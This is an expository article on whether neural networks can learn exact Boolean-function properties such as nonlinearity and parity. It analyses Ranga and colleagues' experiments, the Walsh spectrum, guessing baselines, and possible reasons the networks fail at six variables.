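# Can Neural Networks Learn Exact Combinatorial Properties, and Does Accuracy Hold as Inputs Grow?

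## What would it mean for a network to learn an exact property?

Some properties of discrete objects follow a rule that gives exactly one right answer for each object. For example, counting the ones in a string of bits shows whether their number is odd. Neural networks are instead trained on examples, and researchers usually judge them by how often they are right. Properties with a known rule are useful test cases because researchers can check a network's answers against the rule at any input size and find out whether the network is always right or only nearly always right. The cases that researchers have studied most closely come from the theory of Boolean functions.

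### Boolean functions, parity and nonlinearity

A *Boolean function* of n variables is a rule that gives 0 or 1 for every string of n bits. O'Donnell's *Analysis of Boolean Functions* mentions several things such a rule can describe, including circuits with n inputs and one output, voting rules for elections with two candidates, and properties of graphs, where each bit records whether two points are connected by an edge. The function's *truth table* describes it completely by listing its outputs for all N = 2^n strings in a fixed order. The logical AND of two variables is 1 only when both are 1, so with the inputs in the order 00, 01, 10, 11 its truth table is 0001. The *weight* of a string or table is the number of ones in it, so AND's truth table has weight 1.

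*Parity* is whether the number of ones among a chosen set of bits is odd (1) or even (0). The parity of all the bits of 11010 is 1, and that of 01010 is 0. The same operation is called exclusive-or in logic, and it is equivalent to addition modulo 2. For a network that reads d bits, *full parity* covers all d of them, *sparse parity* covers only a small fixed number k, and *dense parity* covers a number k that grows with d. A program can compute parity with one bit of memory, which it flips whenever it reads a 1. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) chooses parity as a "mechanistically easy but practically hard" problem for testing language-model architectures.

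An *affine function* is a parity of some of the variables, possibly with its output flipped. Each variable is either in the parity or out of it, which makes N parities (the empty one is the constant 0), and flipping doubles the count to 2N. "Affine" and "linear" refer here to arithmetic modulo 2. Parities are the simplest functions in that arithmetic, but they are not simple in terms of the weighted sums of ordinary numbers that a network uses.

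The *nonlinearity* of a function f, written nl(f), is the smallest number of truth-table entries that must change to make f affine. It matters in cryptography because an attacker can approximate a function of low nonlinearity by an affine one (Ranga, Chattopadhyay and Chattopadhyay, 2025, *Learning Nonlinearity of Boolean Functions*).

One could find the nonlinearity by comparing f with all 2N affine tables, but there is a tidier way. For each of the N parities, count the rows of the truth table where f agrees with it and subtract the rows where f disagrees. The N resulting numbers are the *Walsh spectrum* of f, written W_f. If f disagrees with a parity on D rows, it agrees on N - D, so the Walsh number is W = N - 2D, and D = 2^(n-1) - W/2. The flipped version of the same parity disagrees with f on the other N - D rows, which is 2^(n-1) + W/2. Whichever of the two is nearer lies at distance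 2^(n-1) - |W|/2. The nearest affine function overall belongs to the parity with the largest |W|, which gives

nl(f) = 2^(n-1) - (1/2) max|W_f|.

We can compute the Walsh numbers of AND on two variables by hand. We recode its truth table, 0001, by writing 1 for 0 and -1 for 1, which gives (1, 1, 1, -1), and recode each parity's table the same way. Multiplying the matching entries of AND and a parity gives 1 where the two functions agree and -1 where they disagree, and the sum of the four products is the Walsh number for that parity.

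| Parity | Its table | Recoded | Sum of products with (1, 1, 1, -1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant 0 | 0000 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 + 1 + 1 - 1 = 2 |
| second variable | 0101 | (1, -1, 1, -1) | 1 - 1 + 1 + 1 = 2 |
| first variable | 0011 | (1, 1, -1, -1) | 1 + 1 - 1 + 1 = 2 |
| both variables | 0110 | (1, -1, -1, 1) | 1 - 1 - 1 - 1 = -2 |

The Walsh spectrum of AND is (2, 2, 2, -2), its largest absolute value is 2, and the nonlinearity is 2 - 1 = 1. Changing the last entry of 0001 confirms this, since it gives 0000, which is constant and therefore affine. The -2 means that AND is far from the parity of both variables and close to the complement of that parity, 1001.

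No function of two variables has higher nonlinearity than AND. The squares of the Walsh numbers always add up to N^2, so at least one Walsh number must have an absolute value of √N or more. Nonlinearity therefore never exceeds 2^(n-1) - 2^(n/2-1). *Monotone but Exciting* (2026) states this bound and that only functions of an even number of variables can reach it. The bound is 1 for two variables, 6 for four and 28 for six.

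Calculating any of this doesn't require a neural network, because an algorithm called the fast Walsh transform computes the whole spectrum from the truth table in roughly N log N steps, or 384 additions and subtractions for a function of six variables. Çalık (2013), in *Nonlinearity Computation for Sparse Boolean Functions*, puts the transform's practical limit at about 40 variables, where the table alone has a trillion entries. Ranga and colleagues took up the problem partly because it lacks the ambiguity of tasks such as image recognition, so a network might be able to generalise perfectly.

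### What training does

A *neural network* is a function with adjustable numbers in it. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, build it from neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The multipliers are also called weights, but they are unrelated to the weight of a bit string. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the previous one as its inputs. The multipliers and constants are the network's *parameters*, and *initialisation* is the random choice of their values before training.

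The *training set* consists of m examples, each an input paired with its right answer. A *loss function* measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. *Gradient descent* calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the average loss, moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. Researchers want the network to do well on inputs it was not trained on, so they also test it on a separate set of examples, the *test set*. A network that does well on the training set but badly on the test set has *overfitted*. Where the right answer is a whole number, researchers can round the output, so that 2.8 counts as 3, and the network can be exactly right even if none of its parameters is a whole number.

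### Completing one table, or reading many

"Learning Boolean functions" can mean two quite different tasks, and it is easy to mistakenly apply a result about one to the other.

In one task, the network receives some rows of a single function's truth table and must predict the rest. Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026) study this task in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* and measure error as the share of all N inputs on which the prediction is wrong. Here the network reads one input string at a time, so d = n. The known rows do not determine the others, because if m of the N rows are known, 2^(N-m) different functions fit them perfectly. For a function of five variables with 24 of its 32 rows known, 256 functions fit. Whether the network learns the right one depends on which of them the training method favours. Ghoukasian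 and Kratsios point to growing evidence that networks trained by gradient descent can fit their data without recovering the underlying rule. They instead propose inferring a logical circuit from the known rows and converting it into a network.

The other task is to compute a property of a function from its truth table. Each training example pairs a complete truth table with the value of that property. For nonlinearity on two variables, 0001 is paired with 1, and 0110, which is a parity, is paired with 0. The network is given every row of the table, but it must generalize to functions that were not in the training set. Ranga and colleagues gave their networks this task. Its input is much larger than the number of variables suggests, since d = N.

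| Variables (n) | Bits the network reads (N) | Affine functions (2N) | Possible tables (2^N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 32 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | 64 | about 4.3 billion |
| 6 | 64 | 128 | about 1.8 × 10^19 |

Each additional variable doubles the length of the table and squares the number of possible tables. A computer that handled a billion tables a second would take about four seconds to get through the five-variable functions and about 585 years to get through the six-variable ones. Brute force is still feasible at five variables, and *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports two measures of complexity for every five-variable function. At six variables, any training or test set can only be a tiny sample of the possible functions.

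Parity appears in both tasks, which adds to the confusion. It is a Boolean function, with a table that a network might complete, and it is also a property of tables, since a table's weight can be odd or even. Computing a property from tables is formally the same as completing one enormous table. For example, the nonlinearity of four-variable functions is a function of 16 bits, so its table has 65,536 rows, each containing a small whole number. Research on the parity of d bits is therefore relevant to nonlinearity, provided that d is matched to the length of the table (16, 32 or 64) and not to the number of variables (4, 5 or 6).

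### Accuracy and exactness

A network can be right very often without having learned the rule. For example, AND on 20 bits is 1 for only one of the 1,048,576 possible strings, so a predictor that always answers 0 is more than 99.9999% accurate on uniformly random strings. If the string of all ones made up half of the test inputs, the same predictor would score 50%.

In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) distinguish statistical learning from *exact learning* in general terms. Statistical learning aims for low average error over inputs from some distribution, normally the training distribution. Exact learning requires the right answer on every allowed input, which is the same as making no errors under any distribution of those inputs. They argue that statistical success does not guarantee exact success, and there is a formal theory of what exact learning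 requires.

The kind of shortcut that works for AND fails for parity. A predictor that ignores even one of the relevant bits is right on exactly half of all strings, because flipping that bit changes the right answer but not the prediction. A function's *sensitivity* at a given input is the number of single-bit flips that change its output, and its *average sensitivity* is the mean over all inputs. Full parity has sensitivity d at every input, while AND has sensitivity 0 at nearly every input when d is large. Accuracy of 90% on uniformly random strings is therefore much more informative about a network trained on full parity than about one trained on AND, although it still falls short of exactness.

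The same error rate also produces more wrong answers as the input space grows. An error rate of 0.5% means about 330 wrong answers over all four-variable tables, and would mean about 9 × 10^16 over all six-variable tables. Ranga and colleagues allow that a reasonably small error rate could be acceptable for some purposes, but a network can be very accurate without having learned the rule.

Checking that a function is exactly linear also takes far more queries than checking that it is close to linear. O'Donnell (2021) notes that if we can only query a function on n-bit strings, we need all 2^n values to be certain that it is linear, meaning that it is a parity. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld published a test in 1990 that picks two random strings x and y and checks whether f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y), with all addition modulo 2. A function that passes with probability 1 - ε agrees with some parity on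 all but at most a fraction ε of inputs. That is a strong result for three queries, but it is about accuracy rather than exact linearity.

### Two ways for inputs to grow

"Does accuracy hold as inputs grow?" is also ambiguous. It can mean training a new network at each input size, testing it at that size, and tracking how much data or computation is needed. Or it can mean training one network and testing it on longer inputs than any in its training set. Staying correct in this second setting is called *length generalisation*.

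In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) study both how well models learn a task at the trained lengths and how well they generalize to other lengths, on tasks that include parity. To measure learning at the trained lengths, they search for the smallest training set with which at least one of fifteen training runs succeeds, and repeat the search for different maximum lengths. They observe that most earlier work looked only at generalization to other lengths, and found that transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, could handle new strings of the lengths they were trained on but fail on other lengths.

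Length generalisation does not guarantee exactness either. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) defines it to mean that, for any permitted error rate, training on large enough inputs must produce a model that stays within that rate at every larger size. A model could meet that standard for a small permitted error rate and still get some strings wrong at every length.

The second kind of growth is possible only for networks that accept inputs of different lengths. Transformers do, and so do recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry a summary forward. A plain layered network has a fixed number of inputs, so one built for 16-bit tables cannot take the 32-bit table of a five-variable function, and researchers must train another. Ranga and colleagues trained a separate network for each size to learn nonlinearity, reaching 99.5% test accuracy at four variables and 96.2% at five before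 failing at six. Their results therefore concern the first kind of growth. The steps are also large, because each added variable doubles the input, from 32 bits at five variables to 64 at six, whereas a parity problem can grow by a single bit.

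## Can a network predict a function's nonlinearity from its truth table?

Ranga and colleagues first trained networks to produce a function's whole Walsh spectrum, from which a short formula gives the nonlinearity. This worked at every size they tried, from two to ten variables. They then trained networks on only truth tables and nonlinearities, so the networks had to learn the whole computation. This worked only for four and five variables, and with some errors.

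### Learning the Walsh spectrum

Each Walsh number is a weighted sum of the entries of the function's recoded truth table, as in the hand calculation for AND, and the weights are the entries of a parity's recoded table. The N recoded parity tables, stacked as rows, form an N × N matrix of 1s and -1s called the *Walsh-Hadamard matrix*, H. If the function's recoded table is the column v, its Walsh spectrum is Hv.

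The network for this task was a single linear layer of N neurons. Each neuron has one multiplier for each table entry, so the layer, like H, is an N × N grid of numbers, but its numbers start out random. Ranga and colleagues trained the network on truth tables paired with their Walsh spectra, and the grid converged to H.

N examples are enough to determine H if their recoded tables are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. With two variables, for example, the table 0000 becomes (1, 1, 1, 1) and has the spectrum (4, 0, 0, 0), while 1000 becomes (-1, 1, 1, 1) and has the spectrum (2, -2, -2, -2). The recoded tables differ only in their first entry, by 2, and the spectra differ by (2, 2, 2, 2), so the first column of H must be (1, 1, 1, 1). The tables 0100 and 0010 give the second and third columns in the same way. The spectrum of 0000 is the sum of all four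 columns, so subtracting the first three leaves the fourth. These four examples therefore determine all 16 entries of H, and so the spectrum of every two-variable function.

Each neuron has N unknown multipliers, and N examples give N equations for them. If the examples are linearly independent, the equations have only one solution. This is ordinary linear regression on noiseless data, so with a squared-error loss, gradient descent can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. At ten variables, 1,024 linearly independent examples determine all 1,048,576 multipliers, and therefore the spectra of about 1.8 × 10^308 functions.

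This is exact learning, and we can confirm it without testing any tables. Walsh numbers have the form N - 2D, so they are always even. If the errors in a neuron's multipliers add up to less than 1, rounding its output to the nearest even number gives the right answer for every possible table.

According to Ranga and colleagues, the advantages of this approach are that the network is interpretable and that it offers some guarantee of working for more variables. But the network outputs only the Walsh spectrum, so someone still has to program the nonlinear last step of taking the largest absolute value. The training data also contain most of the solution, because whoever prepares them must first compute each example's Walsh spectrum by a conventional method.

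### A network built to hold the exact answer

For the harder task, Ranga and colleagues began with a network whose structure matches the definition of nonlinearity. It has 2N neurons, one for each affine function, followed by a step that takes the minimum of their outputs. With the right parameters, each neuron computes the distance between f and its affine function a:

distance = (weight of a) + (number of rows where f = 1 and a = 0) - (number of rows where f = 1 and a = 1).

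The weight of a is its distance from the all-zero table. Each 1 in f adds 1 to this distance where a is 0 and subtracts 1 where a is 1. For example, the distance between AND (0001) and the affine function 1001 is 2 + 0 - 1 = 1. When a is fixed, the distance is a weighted sum of the entries of f plus a constant, which a neuron can compute.

The network can therefore represent nonlinearity exactly, and it needs only 2N(N + 1) parameters, which is 544 for four variables and 2,112 for five. But when Ranga and colleagues trained it on truth tables and their nonlinearities, it did not converge to the right parameters or to any equivalent set. Reordering the 2N neurons gives an equivalent set, because it doesn't matter which neuron handles which affine function. There are (2N)! possible orders, which is 40,320 for two variables and about 2.6 × 10^35 for four.

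Ranga and colleagues had expected the failure. A function's Walsh spectrum gives each of N neurons its own number to match, while its nonlinearity is a single number that has to guide all 2N neurons. Taking the minimum makes this worse because the loss on each example depends only on the neuron with the smallest output. Gradient descent therefore adjusts only that neuron, even if it is the wrong one. This may have contributed to the failure, though Ranga and colleagues did not test it separately.

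### Deeper networks

They had more success with ordinary layered networks much larger than the exact solution requires. They chose the width of the first layer by trial and error and halved it at each later layer until one neuron remained, whose output was the predicted nonlinearity. Between layers they used ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

| | Four variables | Five variables |
|---|---|---|
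| Neurons in each layer | 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 | 512, 256, 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 |
| Parameters | 3,881 | 192,169 |
| Training examples | about 30,000 | about 200,000 |
| Share of all functions | nearly half | about 1 in 21,000 |
| Training accuracy | 99.7% | 98.2% |
| Test accuracy | 99.5% | 96.2% |

(The paper prints 192,196 parameters for the larger network, but the layer sizes it lists give 192,169, so two digits have probably changed places.)

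The five-variable result is arguably more impressive, despite its lower accuracy. At four variables, the training set contained about seven of the 16 tables that differ from a typical test table in one entry. At five variables, only about one test table in 670 would have had even one such neighbour in the training set, if the training examples were a uniform sample. The five-variable network must therefore have learned something that applies well beyond the neighbourhood of its examples.

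Neither network fitted its training set perfectly. At five variables, training accuracy was 98.2%, which means the network gave wrong answers for about 3,600 functions it had been trained on. Failure to generalise therefore explains only some of the errors.

Lack of capacity cannot explain them either, because both networks are large enough to hold the exact rule. The minimum of two distances p and q is p - ReLU(p - q). For p = 3 and q = 1, this is 3 - 2 = 1. Two neurons can therefore handle a pair of distances, one passing on p and the other computing ReLU(p - q), and the next layer can do the subtraction in its weighted sums. A four-variable function has 32 distances, which make 16 pairs and need 32 neurons. The 16 minima make eight pairs, which need 16 neurons, and so on through layers of 8, 4 and 2 neurons to a single output. These are the sizes of the last six layers of the four-variable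 network, and its first layer of 64 only has to pass the input along. The same construction fits inside the five-variable network, with three layers to spare. Ranga and colleagues measured the trained networks' accuracy but did not compare their parameters with such a solution, so how the networks arrive at their answers is unknown.

The approach stopped working at six variables. Ranga and colleagues tried up to 20 times as many parameters, twice as many layers and five times as many examples, the most their system allowed. Relative to the five-variable network, that would be about 3.8 million parameters, 20 layers and a million examples, or one in every 18 trillion six-variable functions. The exact network described above, with one neuron for each affine function, needs only 8,320 parameters at this size. The causes of the failure might include too few examples, too little computation or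 a difficulty in the property itself.

The networks also failed at three variables, where there are only 256 functions, which the paper suggests were too few to learn from. Accuracy therefore does not simply decline as the number of variables grows. The failure at three variables matters little in practice, though, since all 256 answers could be stored in a list.

### What guessing would score

To interpret these accuracies, we need to know how often each nonlinearity occurs. The tutorial *Logic Functions for Cryptography* (Butler and Sasao, 2009) gives the counts for all 65,536 four-variable functions.

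| Nonlinearity | Number of functions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 0.05% |
| 1 | 512 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 3,840 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 17,920 | 27.3% |
| 4 | 28,000 | 42.7% |
| 5 | 14,336 | 21.9% |
| 6 | 896 | 1.4% |

The first four counts follow a simple rule. Any two affine functions on four variables differ in at least eight rows, so a table that is three or fewer changes away from one of them is at least five away from all the others. The number of functions with nonlinearity k, for k up to 3, is therefore 32 times the number of ways to choose k rows out of 16. For k = 3 this is 32 × 560 = 17,920. The rule fails at k = 4 because a table can be four changes away from several affine functions at once. It would give 58,240 functions, but there are only 28,000, so each has about two nearest affine functions on average. Functions with nonlinearity 6, the upper bound for four variables, are called *bent*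 functions, and each has 16 nearest affine functions.

A predictor that ignores its input and always answers 4 is right 42.7% of the time. Ranga and colleagues found that adding a layer of 128 neurons to their four-variable network did not improve accuracy, but removing layers reduced it to about 40%. They do not discuss that figure, but the smaller networks were probably giving a constant answer of 4. A network that learned nothing from its inputs would be likely to do this, because the constant output with the lowest squared error is the mean nonlinearity, 3.83, and the one with the lowest absolute error is the median, 4. Both count as 4 after rounding. The similar accuracy therefore suggests that the smaller networks learned nothing about individual functions, rather than a cruder version of the rule. If only the first layer was missing, the remaining network could still have represented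 nonlinearity exactly.

A predictor that uses only the table's weight, the number of ones in it, can do much better than one that always gives the same answer. Butler and Sasao break down the nonlinearity counts by weight. For example, all 1,820 tables of weight 4 have nonlinearity 4, as do 10,920 of the 12,870 tables of weight 8. Choosing the most common nonlinearity for each weight gives the right answer for 48,210 functions, or 73.6%. The 99.5% accuracy is far higher, so the network must have used the arrangement of the ones as well as their number. The collapsed networks apparently did not use even the number of ones.

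Always guessing the most common nonlinearity becomes less accurate as variables are added. Hopp, Ellingsen and colleagues (2020) counted the nonlinearities of all five-variable functions for *Thickness distribution of Boolean functions in 4 and 5 variables*, and confirmed an earlier count. The most common value is 10, and always guessing it would score 32.9%, so the accuracy of 96.2% is also well above guessing. For six variables, the most common value is 22, which accounts for 27.6% of functions according to counts on the Wikiversity page *Nonlinearity of Boolean functions*. Ranga and colleagues give no accuracy for their six-variable networks, which would help show whether the networks had partly learned to predict nonlinearity or did no better than always guessing 22.

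### How many functions the networks get wrong

Applying the test error to every four-variable function gives an estimate of 330 wrong answers. The true number is probably nearer 270, because the network was slightly more accurate on its training functions, which make up nearly half of the total. At five variables the test error is 3.8%, which would be about 163 million functions.

Cryptographic designers want functions with high nonlinearity and avoid those with very low nonlinearity, but almost all functions lie in between. Hopp and colleagues counted about 74 million five-variable functions with a nonlinearity of 6 or less, and about 27 million with the maximum of 12. A network could be wrong about every one of these and still have an accuracy above 96.2%.

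The network may be less reliable for functions with low nonlinearity because its training set may have contained none of them. If Ranga and colleagues drew their 200,000 training examples uniformly, there is about a 0.3% chance that they included any of the 64 affine functions, and only about a 10% chance that they included any function with a nonlinearity of 0 or 1. Without such examples, the network would have to extrapolate to those values, and a high average accuracy doesn't show that it can.

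For four variables, Ranga and colleagues publish confusion matrices, which count how often the network gave each answer for each true value. They publish none for five variables, where rare values are a greater concern. They could also have tested the five-variable network on all 4.3 billion functions. Each prediction takes about 191,000 multiplications, so the full test would take about 8 × 10^14. A graphics processor that performs ten trillion multiplications a second could finish in under two minutes, not counting overhead.

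A more serious omission is that Ranga and colleagues report one accuracy for each network, with no results from repeated runs with different random initialisations. Training from a different starting point can produce a different network, and the collapse to about 40% suggests that runs on this problem can fail completely. Without repeated runs, we can't tell whether 96.2% is typical for five variables or the best of several attempts. The failure at six variables is good evidence that the task was hard for these networks on the available hardware, but it does not establish that layered networks cannot learn the task at that size, because a design that fails from one starting point might succeed from another.

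### Comparison with the fast Walsh transform

The networks have no practical advantage at any size over the fast Walsh transform, which is always right and does far less arithmetic.

| Variables | Fast Walsh transform (additions and subtractions) | Trained network (multiplications) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 3,754 |
| 5 | 160 | 191,146 |

The five-variable network does over a thousand times as much arithmetic as the transform and still gets one function in 26 wrong. The two columns count different operations, and the transform also needs a final pass through N numbers to find the largest absolute value, but neither changes the comparison much. Ranga and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are slower and use more memory. They point out that the first hidden layer alone multiplies by a matrix larger than N × N, which already makes the network slower than computing the Walsh spectrum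 without the fast algorithm. The single linear layer that learned the Walsh spectrum is exact, but it needs N^2 multiplications, or about a million at ten variables, compared with 10,240 additions and subtractions for the fast transform.

Training takes additional computation, and it depends on the algorithm that the network would replace, because the correct nonlinearity of every training example has to be computed first. That is easy at these sizes. *Nonlinearities of 4-variable Boolean functions ordered lexicographically* (Uyan, 2012) lists the answers for all 65,536 four-variable functions, so a program could look them up. SageMath, a free mathematics system, has a built-in command for nonlinearity, which returns 112 for an eight-variable example in the documentation for the module *Boolean functions* (Makarim and Laigle-Chapuy).

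Truth tables are too long for a network to read when functions exceed the transform's limit of about 40 variables, which is where a faster approximate method might be more useful. Çalık avoids the table by working from the function's *algebraic normal form*, a formula that writes the function as a sum modulo 2 of products of variables. If the formula has few terms, his algorithm can find the exact nonlinearity of functions too large for the transform by turning the calculation into an integer optimisation problem.

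The experiments are therefore useful as a test of what training can find. The exact answer is quick to compute, which helps because researchers can generate unlimited training data without label errors.

### Related work

Nobody appears to have published a replication of these experiments or a successful network for six variables. The closest related work addresses the simpler question of whether a function is bent. *Properties of Bent Functions in the Truth Domain* (2019) compares how well standard machine-learning methods separate bent functions from others. Always answering "not bent" is right for 98.6% of four-variable functions, and at six variables it is wrong for one function in about 3.4 billion. A classifier's accuracy therefore means little unless the test set contains a substantial share of bent functions.

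Other recent work searches for highly nonlinear functions instead of predicting the nonlinearity of given ones. *A Systematic Study on the Design of Odd-Sized Highly Nonlinear Boolean Functions* (2025) uses evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly alter candidate functions and keep the better ones. *Monotone but Exciting* applies the same approach to monotone functions, whose output never falls from 1 to 0 when an input changes from 0 to 1. These searches score many candidates, but they would probably gain little from a learned predictor, because the exact nonlinearity is quick to compute from the Walsh spectrum and a randomly drawn training set would contain few of the rare functions they target. For an odd number of variables n up to seven, the highest possible nonlinearity is 2^(n-1) - 2^((n-1)/2). This is 12 for five variables, and only 0.6% of five-variable functions reach it.

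Ranga and colleagues propose a different task for future work, which is to have a network decide whether a function is linear by reading as few entries of its truth table as possible. This could save time over the fast Walsh transform, which must read the whole table. The network would have to compete with the three-query test of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, and like that test, it could not be exact.

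## What could explain the failure to predict nonlinearity at six variables?

Ranga and colleagues attribute the failure to requirements that "grow very quickly", and note that the number of functions also grows quickly. A more specific possible explanation, which they do not mention, is that predicting nonlinearity accurately also means predicting the parity of the whole truth table. A function's nonlinearity is odd exactly when its truth table contains an odd number of ones, and the table grows from 32 bits at five variables to 64 at six.

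### Nonlinearity contains parity

Suppose n is at least 2. The two constant functions have weights 0 and N, and every other affine function is 1 on exactly half of the rows, so its weight is N/2. All three numbers are even. Now take any function f and any affine function a, and let c be the number of rows where both are 1. The two tables differ wherever exactly one of them has a 1, so

distance = (weight of f) + (weight of a) - 2c.

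The last two terms are even, so the distance from f to any affine function is odd exactly when the weight of f is odd. The nonlinearity is the distance to the nearest affine function, so it is also odd exactly when the weight is odd. For example, AND on two variables has weight 1 and nonlinearity 1.

The published counts agree with the proof. In Butler and Sasao's breakdown of the four-variable functions, odd nonlinearities occur only at odd weights. The counts in *Nonlinearity of Boolean functions* show that exactly half of the functions have odd nonlinearity at each of four, five and six variables.

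Changing any single entry of any truth table therefore changes the nonlinearity by exactly 1. The change moves f one step closer to or further from each affine function, so the smallest distance changes by at most 1. It can't stay the same, because the weight switches between odd and even and the nonlinearity switches with it. So nonlinearity has sensitivity N at every table, the highest possible, as full parity does.

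### What an accuracy above 50% requires

We can turn a network that predicts nonlinearity into a classifier for the parity of the table by keeping only whether its prediction is odd or even. The classifier is right whenever the predicted nonlinearity is right or off by an even amount, so it is at least as accurate as the network.

Half of all tables have odd weight. If the parity of the prediction is unrelated to the parity of the table, the two match on half of uniformly random tables, so the network can't predict nonlinearity exactly on more than 50% of them. The same limit applies to any network that ignores even one entry, as it does when the task is to predict parity itself.

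At five variables, 96.2% accuracy on uniformly random tables would therefore imply at least 96.2% accuracy on the parity of a table's 32 bits. Flipping any given entry would also change the prediction by exactly 1 on at least 92.4% of tables, because each wrong answer can affect only one pair of tables that differ in that entry.

The paper does not say how Ranga and colleagues drew their tables (a reader would have to work that out from the code they released), so this conclusion is conditional on uniform sampling. Two other methods show why it matters:

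- **Random formulas of low degree.** As Bakoev (2019), in *Distribution of the Boolean Functions of n Variables*, notes, half of all Boolean functions have the maximum algebraic degree, meaning that their algebraic normal form includes the product of all n variables. These are exactly the functions of odd weight. Tables generated from formulas without that product would all have even weight, and the network would not need to learn parity at all.
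- **Choosing the weight first.** At five variables, a table with eight or fewer ones has a nonlinearity equal to its weight, because every affine function other than the constant 0 has at least 16 ones. The same is true of tables with eight or fewer zeros, with zeros counted instead. If every weight from 0 to 32 were equally likely, counting would give the right answer for 18 of the 33 weights. Among uniformly random tables, only 0.7% are so lopsided.

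### Does containing parity make nonlinearity hard to learn?

The difficulty of learning parity does not necessarily explain the failure. The weight of a truth table, meaning the number of ones in it, also determines its parity, and a single neuron can compute the weight by giving every entry a multiplier of 1. Gradient descent finds those multipliers easily because the problem is ordinary linear regression. We then get the parity by checking whether the output is odd, a step the network never has to learn. Theorems about training networks on parity tie success on full parity to the initialisation, but they concern examples labelled only with the parity. Nonlinearity labels carry more information, so the theorems do not transfer directly.

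The published counts suggest how parity could hinder training, though this is an inference, not something Ranga and colleagues observed. Tables of even and odd weight have almost the same average nonlinearity: 3.82 and 3.84 at four variables, 9.31 and 9.29 at five, and 21.542 and 21.547 at six. At six variables, a network that learned only the parity could reduce its mean squared error by only about three parts in a million. Parity becomes useful only once the network has narrowed the answer down to a few neighbouring values.

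Conversely, a network can learn a lot about nonlinearity without learning parity. At six variables, always answering with the mean gives a mean squared error of 2.42. Suppose that a network answered 21.5 whenever the nonlinearity was 21 or 22, 19.5 whenever it was 19 or 20, and so on. Its mean squared error would be 0.25, about 90% lower, but half of its answers would be wrong after rounding up. A researcher who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the network had largely failed.

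This also makes it harder to interpret the results of the smaller four-variable networks, whose accuracy fell to about 40%. They probably gave a constant answer, but the accuracy alone does not rule out that they learned something other than parity.

### Structurally different functions

The variety of functions also increases sharply at six variables. Two functions f and g are *equivalent* if

g(x) = f(Mx + a) + b·x + c,

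where M is an invertible matrix of bits, a and b are strings of n bits, c is a single bit, and all arithmetic is modulo 2. In other words, we can turn f into g by an affine change of variables followed by adding an affine function. OR and AND on two variables are equivalent, for example, because adding 0110 to AND's table, 0001, gives OR's table, 0111. Equivalent functions have the same nonlinearity, because these operations turn affine functions into affine functions and preserve distances.

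OEIS's *Number of equivalence classes of Boolean functions modulo linear functions* lists 8 classes for four variables, 48 for five and 150,357 for six. Braeken, Borissov and colleagues give the same counts for five and six variables in *Classification of Boolean Functions of 6 Variables or Less* (2005), and credit them to Berlekamp and Welch and to Maiorana. According to *Computing the Number of Equivalent Classes on R(s,n)/R(k,n)* (2019), Maiorana classified the six-variable functions in 1991 by breaking them down into five-variable ones.

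If a network predicted nonlinearity by learning to recognise classes, the task would be much harder at six variables. The 200,000 five-variable examples average about 4,200 per class, although the classes differ greatly in size. At six variables there are about 1.65 × 10^14 ways to choose M, a, b and c, so no class can contain more than that many functions, or about one in 111,700 of all six-variable functions. A uniform sample of a million functions would include, on average, at most about nine from any one class.

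But the number of classes would not matter to a network that had learned to compute the distances and take the minimum, because that rule is the same for every class. Nobody knows how the five-variable network gets its answers, so the growth in the number of classes is a possible explanation, but there is no direct evidence for it.

### Coverage

The training set covered about 46% of all tables at four variables and about 0.005% at five. The eight classes at four variables show how much a network could gain from the higher coverage. Braeken and colleagues give the size of the largest class, and the other figures follow from the number of tables at each nonlinearity.

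| Nonlinearity | Functions in the class | Single-entry changes that lower it by 1 | Single-entry changes that raise it by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 512 | 1 | 15 |
| 2 | 3,840 | 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 17,920 | 3 | 13 |
| 4 | 1,120 | 16 | 0 |
| 4 | 26,880 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 14,336 | 15 | 1 |
| 6 | 896 | 16 | 0 |

Changing one entry of a table always changes its nonlinearity by exactly one, so copying the answer of a neighbour (a table that differs in one entry) is always wrong, but combining the answers of several neighbours works well. If some of a table's neighbours in the training set have nonlinearity 3 and others have 5, the table must have nonlinearity 4. If they all have the same value, the answer is one more or one less, and we can choose whichever is more common. With 46% of tables in a random training set, this rule would be right for about 94% of the remaining tables.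 The network's 99.5% is higher, but it's weaker evidence that the network learned a general rule than it seems.

Low coverage doesn't explain the failure at six variables well. Coverage, the share of all functions that appear in the training set, had already fallen by a factor of about 10,000 between four and five variables, yet accuracy fell by only 3.3 percentage points. At five variables, hardly any test table would have had a neighbour in a random training set. Examples weren't obviously scarce relative to the size of the exact network either, with about 95 per parameter at five variables and up to 120 at six. A million examples might still be too few for gradient descent to find the rule, but low coverage doesn't show that they are.

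### Equivalent solutions

Ranga and colleagues link the failure of their exact network to its (2N)! equivalent solutions, one for each order of its neurons. This number grows from about 10^89 at five variables to about 10^215 at six, but it can't be the explanation on its own, because having many equivalent solutions does not prevent gradient descent from finding one of them. Ordinary networks have equivalent solutions too, since reordering a hidden layer's neurons along with their connections never changes what the network computes. The first layer of the network that succeeded at four variables has 64 neurons and therefore 64! orders, about 10^89, while the exact network that failed at four variables has only 32!, about 10^35.

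### Limited computing power

The six-variable networks may have been too small or trained on too little data. From four to five variables, Ranga and colleagues increased the number of parameters about 50-fold and the number of examples nearly sevenfold, yet accuracy fell. From five to six, their system allowed only 20-fold and fivefold increases. However, two network sizes chosen by trial and error are a poor basis for extrapolation.

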